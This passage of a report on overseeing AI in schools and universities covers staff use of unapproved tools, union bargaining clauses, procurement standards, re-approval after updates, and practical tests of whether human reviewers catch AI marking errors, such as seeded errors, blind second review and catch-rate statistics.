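University staff have the same problem. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, reports a survey of 1,960 people from autumn 2025. In the previous six months, 94% had used AI for work, but only 54% knew of any policies or guidelines for doing so. Among executive leaders, 38% knew of none. Since leaders would help write any rules, EDUCAUSE infers that many institutions have none. That seems likely, though some leaders may not have read rules their staff wrote.

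More importantly for oversight, 56% of the survey's respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide. The institution has no contract for those tools, can't see their records, and will not hear from the supplier when a model changes. A ban is unlikely to solve this, as the college in Punjab found. An approved tool that does the same job well, with a single page of rules, would probably work better. The page could list the tasks the tool is for, who oversees it, what staff must check, and where to report a fault.

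### What unions have negotiated

Staff can bargain for time and authority rather than wait for managers to offer them, and American teachers' unions have begun to do so. San Francisco's teachers won limits on AI use in the tentative agreement that ended their four-day strike in February 2026, according to Truthout's *San Francisco Teachers Win Big, Ending City’s First Educator Strike in Decades* (2026). Detroit's teachers ratified a contract with an AI policy in June, as BridgeDetroit's *DPSCD board approves new teacher contract that includes pay raises, AI policy* reports. Several college unions have also agreed terms on AI, according to *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, from the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union.

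The local union in St. Paul, Minnesota, added terms on AI to its contract with help from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which sent it many pages of suggested wording. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* quotes VanDassor of the St. Paul union on the aim: "we need to have humans working with humans."

The AFT's model wording covers shared decisions about AI policy, training, workload protections and a right to audit generative AI systems, according to its *AI Toolkit* (2026). A right to audit could let staff representatives see how often a marking tool is wrong. A workload clause could make the 48 hours budgeted above a commitment that managers can't quietly drop.

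A clause written to protect jobs may not help anyone check AI. SEA's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026), which the Seattle teachers' union put to its district in June, would stop the district from using AI that eliminates, reduces or replaces members' traditional work unless the union agrees in writing. This is an opening proposal, and the final terms may differ. It defines AI to include any software that performs tasks typically requiring human intelligence, such as data analysis, so the clause might cover a program that adds up quiz marks. The union could ask for checking time before giving its agreement, but the district could also satisfy the clause by keeping every post and giving nobody time to check.

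Contracts also go out of date quickly. Education Week (2025) reports that in St. Tammany, Louisiana, the union and the district tend to change their AI rules only when a problem comes up, and that their wording on teachers' intellectual property goes back to 1992. A clause that requires a yearly review of the hours for checking AI output would stay useful longer than one that names particular products.

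### What to demand before buying

A school has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. In CoSN's survey, 56% of districts required suppliers to provide information about product safety, and fewer asked about usability or whether evidence supported the design. Buyers may not know what to ask. A quarter of the technology leaders surveyed had never heard the term "agentic AI", and only 36% could explain it, although suppliers increasingly sell AI agents.

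Any school can use *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards from England's Department for Education, as a specification. The standards, updated in January 2026, are mainly for companies that sell AI to schools and colleges. The table lists their expectations alongside what a buyer could add.

| Demand | What the English standards expect | What to add to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | The ages, subjects and uses the product is for | A list of uses it is not fit for |
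| Testing with teachers and students | Tests with a diverse and realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them | A trial on the school's own work before it pays |
| Usable records | Logs of prompts and answers, and reports that non-experts can understand | The AI's mark, the teacher's mark and the model's version, in a form staff can search |
| Controls to edit and stop | Different permissions for different users, and time limits that teachers can override if they record a reason | Editing before release, and a pause button for named staff |
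| Known failure rates | Robust, transparent evidence for any claims | Error rates by task and student group, with the number of cases tested |
| Notice of model changes | Safety tests on each new version before release | Thirty days' notice, and the old version until the end of term |
| Repair of faults | A formal complaints procedure that resolves safety problems quickly | A deadline for replies, and a shared list of known faults |

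Suppliers are expected to obtain and confirm the contact details of a school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for protecting children, before they activate a product. This is a good model for oversight in general. Marking software, for example, could stay locked until the school has named an overseer and a deputy.

The standards have gaps that matter for marking. The section on logs applies to products that learners use, such as tutors and chatbots, so a marking tool used only by teachers could meet the standards without recording what the AI suggested and what the teacher changed. The Department for Education also sets no maximum error rate. Its most detailed expectations cover harmful content, emotional dependence and students who let the AI do their thinking, and a product could meet these and still mark badly.

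The standards create work for staff too. Products should report to teachers on how long each learner used them, how often learners asked the AI to do the thinking, and how personal the exchanges became. Spending 30 seconds on each report would take a teacher with 150 pupils 75 minutes a week. The department asks suppliers not to overburden the people who read reports on prohibited content, but a school should see all the reports during a trial and decide which ones someone will read.

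Some of the standards' wording is still abstract. The department and the University of Oxford are collecting examples of what the standards would look like in use, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*. Until those examples appear, a buyer can ask the supplier to demonstrate each feature with a recent question from a pupil.

Claims about accuracy need the most careful reading. A supplier that says its tool is "95% accurate" may mean that 95% of its marks were exactly right, or that they were within two marks of a teacher's. The number of scripts tested also matters. If the tool marked five out of 100 scripts wrongly, the true error rate could be from about 1.6% to 11% (at 95% confidence). A school that issues 6,000 marks a year could therefore have from about 100 wrong marks to nearly 700, and the time it needs for checking would vary greatly across that range.

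A chatbot product with good records can save a university money overall, even if it costs more to buy. If staff have to open each conversation separately and search for the relevant exchange, a review might take seven minutes instead of four. Over 720 reviews a month, the difference is 36 hours. If the university pays reviewers £25 an hour, better records would save it £900 a month.

A single primary school can't rewrite a large company's standard terms. Districts, groups of schools and ministries can do more by buying together or keeping a list of approved products, as Singapore does for its universities and colleges. Nearly a quarter of the leaders in CoSN's survey wanted their state to draw up such a list to keep students safe, though few wanted formal requirements.

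### When an update needs fresh approval

An update can substantially change a product that a school chose carefully. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Biranchi Poudyal, Charles Darwin University, Internet Policy Review, November 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tool that a university approves for drafting feedback. A later update lets it propose grades, explain them and upload them to the assessment system. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", so the procedure looks much as it did before.

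Poudyal argues that the university should require new approval before using the tool for grading, because a grade, unlike feedback, often determines whether a student can continue. The people who approved the tool for feedback never considered whether it could support grading, and a supplier's improved performance score doesn't show whether it can.

The same update would have different consequences at two Australian universities that Poudyal describes. Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the judgement. Sydney bans AI-generated marks in assessments that count towards a result, but permits approved uses for feedback. If the new feature came on automatically, a lecturer at Sydney could break the rules by using a tool that was acceptable the day before.

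Suppliers update software all the time, and a committee that had to approve every change would either delay security repairs or start approving updates unread. Poudyal would limit reviews to changes in the tool's educational purpose, its influence on assessment, or the arrangements for human oversight. EU law makes a similar distinction. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification, but some changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are exempt. A university could likewise list routine changes, such as new menu colours or faster loading, that never need committee approval.

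In practice, whoever receives the supplier's notice could ask four questions:

- Does the tool now propose marks, where it used to give only feedback?
- Does it play a different part in decisions about misconduct?
- Does a person now step in later than before?
- Has the update noticeably changed the results on a fixed set of past work?

If any answer is yes, the new version or feature stays off until the person with authority over assessment has reviewed it. Technical and purchasing staff should supply evidence of what changed, and students may notice harms that staff have overlooked. The first three questions follow Poudyal's proposed triggers. The fourth is an addition to cover updates that change the marks a tool gives but not its purpose.

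A department can answer the fourth question by running 100 old scripts, with names removed, through both versions and finding the difference between each script's two marks. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 marks out of 20, their average has a standard error of 0.2 (2 divided by the square root of 100). An average change of half a mark is two and a half times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The department could make half a mark its trigger, and look separately at scripts near the pass mark, where a smaller change could fail a student. For an updated cheating detector, the fixed set should be writing by the university's own students from before AI tools were common, including work by second-language writers.

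This only works if the department knows about the update, and a supplier may not announce one. So the department can also run the 100 scripts on the first of every month, and again just before marking begins.

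## Testing whether the oversight works

Running the same 100 scripts through a marking tool every month will show whether the tool has changed, but not whether the lecturers who approve its marks would notice a wrong one. Often the institution's only evidence about the lecturers is a record of approvals, which doesn't show whether they read the essays.

As Green warned, such approvals can also make a faulty system look safe. The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

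*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight works. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the system has a stop button and that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. The other is an empirical test, which gives the overseer work to check and records whether she finds the errors. An institution can pass the checklist with overseers who catch no errors, but full experiments need expertise that few schools have. The tests below are simple enough for a department to run itself.

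### Override rate and catch rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that the overseer changes or rejects. An override rate of 2% could come from either of these departments, each with 1,000 marks to check:

| | Excellent tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, absent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks from the AI | 20 | 150 |
| Marks the reviewer changes | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong marks she corrects | 20 | 3 |
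| Correct marks she spoils | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong marks that reach students | 0 | 164 |

The second reviewer reads nothing and alters every fiftieth mark so that the log looks respectable. In general,

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate (the share of errors the reviewer finds and corrects), and s is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. Nobody can work out three unknowns from one number.

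Recording why reviewers override an AI's output helps a little in testing whether the oversight works. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to log each override and the reviewer's reason for it. A log full of punctuation changes suggests that reviewers aren't checking the substance.

The number that matters to students is how many errors remain. If reviewers never spoil a correct output, it is

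errors remaining = AI errors × (1 − catch rate)

Reviewers make some correct outputs wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scripts, so the full sum adds the number of correct outputs multiplied by s. Experienced staff may be especially likely to override good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices relied too much on the AI's advice and experts too little. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and people working with it did worse in most conditions.

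### Missed errors and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses missed errors and false alarms with signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is how readily she reports an error for a given amount of evidence. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can catch very different shares of the errors because one objects more readily.

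Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For error checking, H is the share of errors the reviewer flags and F is the share of correct outputs she flags. Z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A higher criterion means she wants stronger evidence before she flags an output.

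Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors proved valid. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72.

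The first row below applies those rates to 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The other rows estimate what would happen if the same people simply became more suspicious.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs questioned | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs questioned, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 10% | 22 | 95 |
| 65% | 23% | 32 or 33 | 217 |
| 80% | 39% | 40 | 367 |

The estimates are rough because they treat 12 people as one average reviewer and assume the evidence follows a bell curve. Still, a manager who tells staff to be more careful may just move them down the table, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. That is acceptable if questioning an output means a quick second look, but a bad idea if it means changing a student's mark. To catch more errors without more false alarms, reviewers need better evidence or more knowledge.

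### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. England's exam boards have long used a version of this to check human examiners. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains that senior examiners agree on the right mark for some scripts, called seeds, which the board mixes at random into the ordinary marking. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), if an examiner's mark on a seed is too far from the agreed one, the system temporarily stops her from marking that question, and her team leader reviews her work and gives feedback.

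A university can adapt this by taking essays whose marks it has already settled, attaching a wrong AI mark to each, and slipping them into the lecturers' queue. The hard part is choosing realistic mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, which makes them harder for reviewers to spot. A lecturer who invents mistakes based on her experience of student teachers may therefore choose ones unlike the tool's. It is better to use errors the tool has actually made.

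The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of either.

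The size of the planted errors also affects the catch rate. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A department that plants only large errors will overstate how well its oversight works, so it should report the catch rates for small and large errors separately. It should also plant errors rarely. More than a quarter of the AI scores in that experiment were altered, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting many can inflate the catch rate.

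If reviewers catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 65%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.65 ± 0.15

or roughly 50% to 80%. If the AI made 50 errors, anything from 10 to 25 of them could remain. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 350 seeds.

If eight lecturers share forty seeds, each gets five, which is far too few to rank them. Airports face this problem when they test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results before judging an individual, and using a large, representative set of images.

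No planted error may ever reach a student or a publication. Exam boards guarantee this by using only the agreed mark for the candidate's result, whatever the examiner gives the seed, as *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes. The same principle works elsewhere if staff plant errors only in copies:

- For marking, the software should block the release of any seeded result, and someone outside the review should hold the list.
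- For a chatbot, the seeds belong in a queue of old conversations and never in a live chat.
- For a research paper, a colleague can alter a separate copy, and the authors submit the untouched original.
- For a laboratory, the faulty protocol should go to a simulator with no connection to the equipment.

Staff should know that seeding happens, though not which items are seeds.

### A blind second review

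Planting errors in the material tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, a second reviewer has to examine a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

If 2% of outputs contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains none is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 149, so the department must examine 149 randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one serious error. If the second reviewer also catches only 65% of the errors she sees, she needs to examine 229 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing one.

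The sample should come from the AI's original outputs, saved before anyone corrected them. If the first reviewer has already removed 65% of the errors, only 0.7% of the released outputs are wrong, and a sample needs 427 released outputs to have the same chance of including an error.

Two independent reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer found 12 errors in the sample, the second found 15, and nine were the same. The first reviewer found nine of the second's 15, or 60%, so her 12 errors are probably about 60% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 18, so both missed about two. The number missed is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the same convincing errors.

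### Review times

Timing data can prove that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a long essay in 40 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that one did, because the lecturer may have left the page open without reading it.

When two reviews are both genuine, the slower one is not necessarily better. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per decision when they had only an AI recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they had to explore the evidence without one, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

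Records of oversight are more useful if they show which sources the reviewer opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one false figure. The reviewer caught none of the false figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but a reviewer who never opens the source can't compare it with the AI's summary.

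### Different groups of students

A review can work well on average but protect one group badly. Suppose the AI gives the wrong mark to 4% of essays by native speakers and 8% of those by second-language writers, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in each group. Wrong marks then remain on 1.4% of the first group's essays and 2.8% of the second's. The review is fair if fairness means catching the same share of errors in each group, but not if it means leaving the same share of essays with a wrong mark. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that anyone testing for unfairness has to choose the standard first.

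A department can test whether the reviewers themselves treat students differently by putting different names on identical scripts. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial of this kind with a planned 3,000 teachers. Each teacher marks one real script with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant the researchers set up to be either fair or harsh. The design can test whether AI narrows or widens any gap in marks between names. The trial's registry entry reports no results.

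Tests should count scores that are too generous separately from those that are too harsh. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. With so few planted scores, this difference could be due to chance, but if reviewers do miss harsh scores more often, whichever group the AI marks harshly will suffer most.

### Whether anyone repaired the fault

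To find out whether reports lead to repairs, a department can take the last 20 faults that staff reported, rerun the original inputs, and count how many still produce the fault. It should also record how long each repair took, because a chatbot fault that affects 60 conversations a month will affect 180 if it takes three months to fix.

This test checks the managers and the supplier more than the reviewers. The Saarland tutors' feedback changed their assistant only once in a semester, so even perfect reviews would have protected few students. Each repaired fault can become a seed for the next round of testing.

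### What raises the catch rate

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one of the best-supported methods. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and parallel marking is an example. According to a summary of earlier experiments in *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. In a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, however, three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

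Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A marking tool that highlights the sentence that earned each point might meet that condition, but a page of fluent reasoning probably wouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. However, the sources an AI cites often don't support its answer.

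The evidence on showing uncertainty is less encouraging. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK puzzles in which they had to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. They compared each form of help with having no AI:

| Help from the AI | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
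| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09, not statistically clear |

In this experiment, a lower criterion meant people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The criterion shifted most with the uncertainty cues, although the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the explanation. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their criterion was no more stable.

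Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed the shift. Such a shift could matter a great deal in a misconduct panel. If an AI's recommendation leads the panel to accept weaker evidence, the panel may convict more innocent students and clear fewer guilty ones, with the same total number of errors.

Word puzzles are very different from marking essays, and results from the most relevant experiment are not yet available. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) registered a Greek trial of oversight training, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, with a planned 1,200 teachers. Half start an eight-week course at once and half wait. After five weeks on using AI, 300 of the first half spend three weeks learning to find errors and bias in its output, while the other 300 learn about digital tools that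 don't use AI. All of them then grade work alongside AI recommendations of varying strictness.

The trial was due to end in June 2026, but no results seem to have appeared. Its design suits this question because the two groups of 300 differ only in what they study in the last three weeks. If each teacher faced one AI error and about half of them caught it, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of around 11 percentage points. The final survey comes straight after the course, so it can't show whether any effect lasts. The team's earlier labelling experiment included no training. For now, a school that buys oversight training should test whether teachers catch planted errors before and after it.

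### When the test fails

The department should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. The ICO advises organisations to document their target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in advance. The catch rate they need is then

required catch rate = 1 − (acceptable error rate / AI error rate)

If the AI gets 5% of marks wrong and the department will accept 1%, reviewers have to catch at least 80% of the errors, and more if they also change correct marks to wrong ones. Reviewers who caught 26 of 40 errors almost certainly fall short, since the upper end of their confidence interval barely reaches 80%.

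The first remedy is to change the design of the review, which requires knowing why people missed the errors. Gaube and colleagues list poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training among the possible causes. A simple way to distinguish some of these is to show a reviewer the seeded errors she missed and ask her to look again without hurrying. If she now sees the problem, she probably needs more time or a better interface, but if she doesn't, she needs subject knowledge or someone else should do the review.

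Adding a second independent reviewer would raise a 65% catch rate to 88% (1 − 0.35²) if the two reviewers' misses were independent. The gain would be smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. The department then has to test again with a larger set of new seeded errors. If reviewers caught 32 of 40 the second time, the 15-point improvement would have a 95% interval from −4 to 34, so the improvement could be luck. With 150 seeded errors in each test, the interval would be about 5 to 25.

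The department can also limit what it uses the AI for. If the AI gets only 2% of short factual answers wrong, catching 65% of those errors leaves 0.7% of the answers wrong, which is within the limit. The department could keep the tool for short factual answers and return the essays to people.

If neither remedy works, the department should withdraw the system. It should also withdraw it, without waiting for the average to improve, if reviewers keep missing a kind of error that could seriously hurt someone. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual review, for when accuracy drops below the agreed level. An exam board in England can't legally remove the reviewer instead, even if she spoils more marks than she corrects, and a university elsewhere would still need someone accountable for the marks.

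Stopping the tool doesn't correct the marks students already have, so someone should recheck those released since the last successful test, starting with the ones close to a pass mark or a degree boundary.
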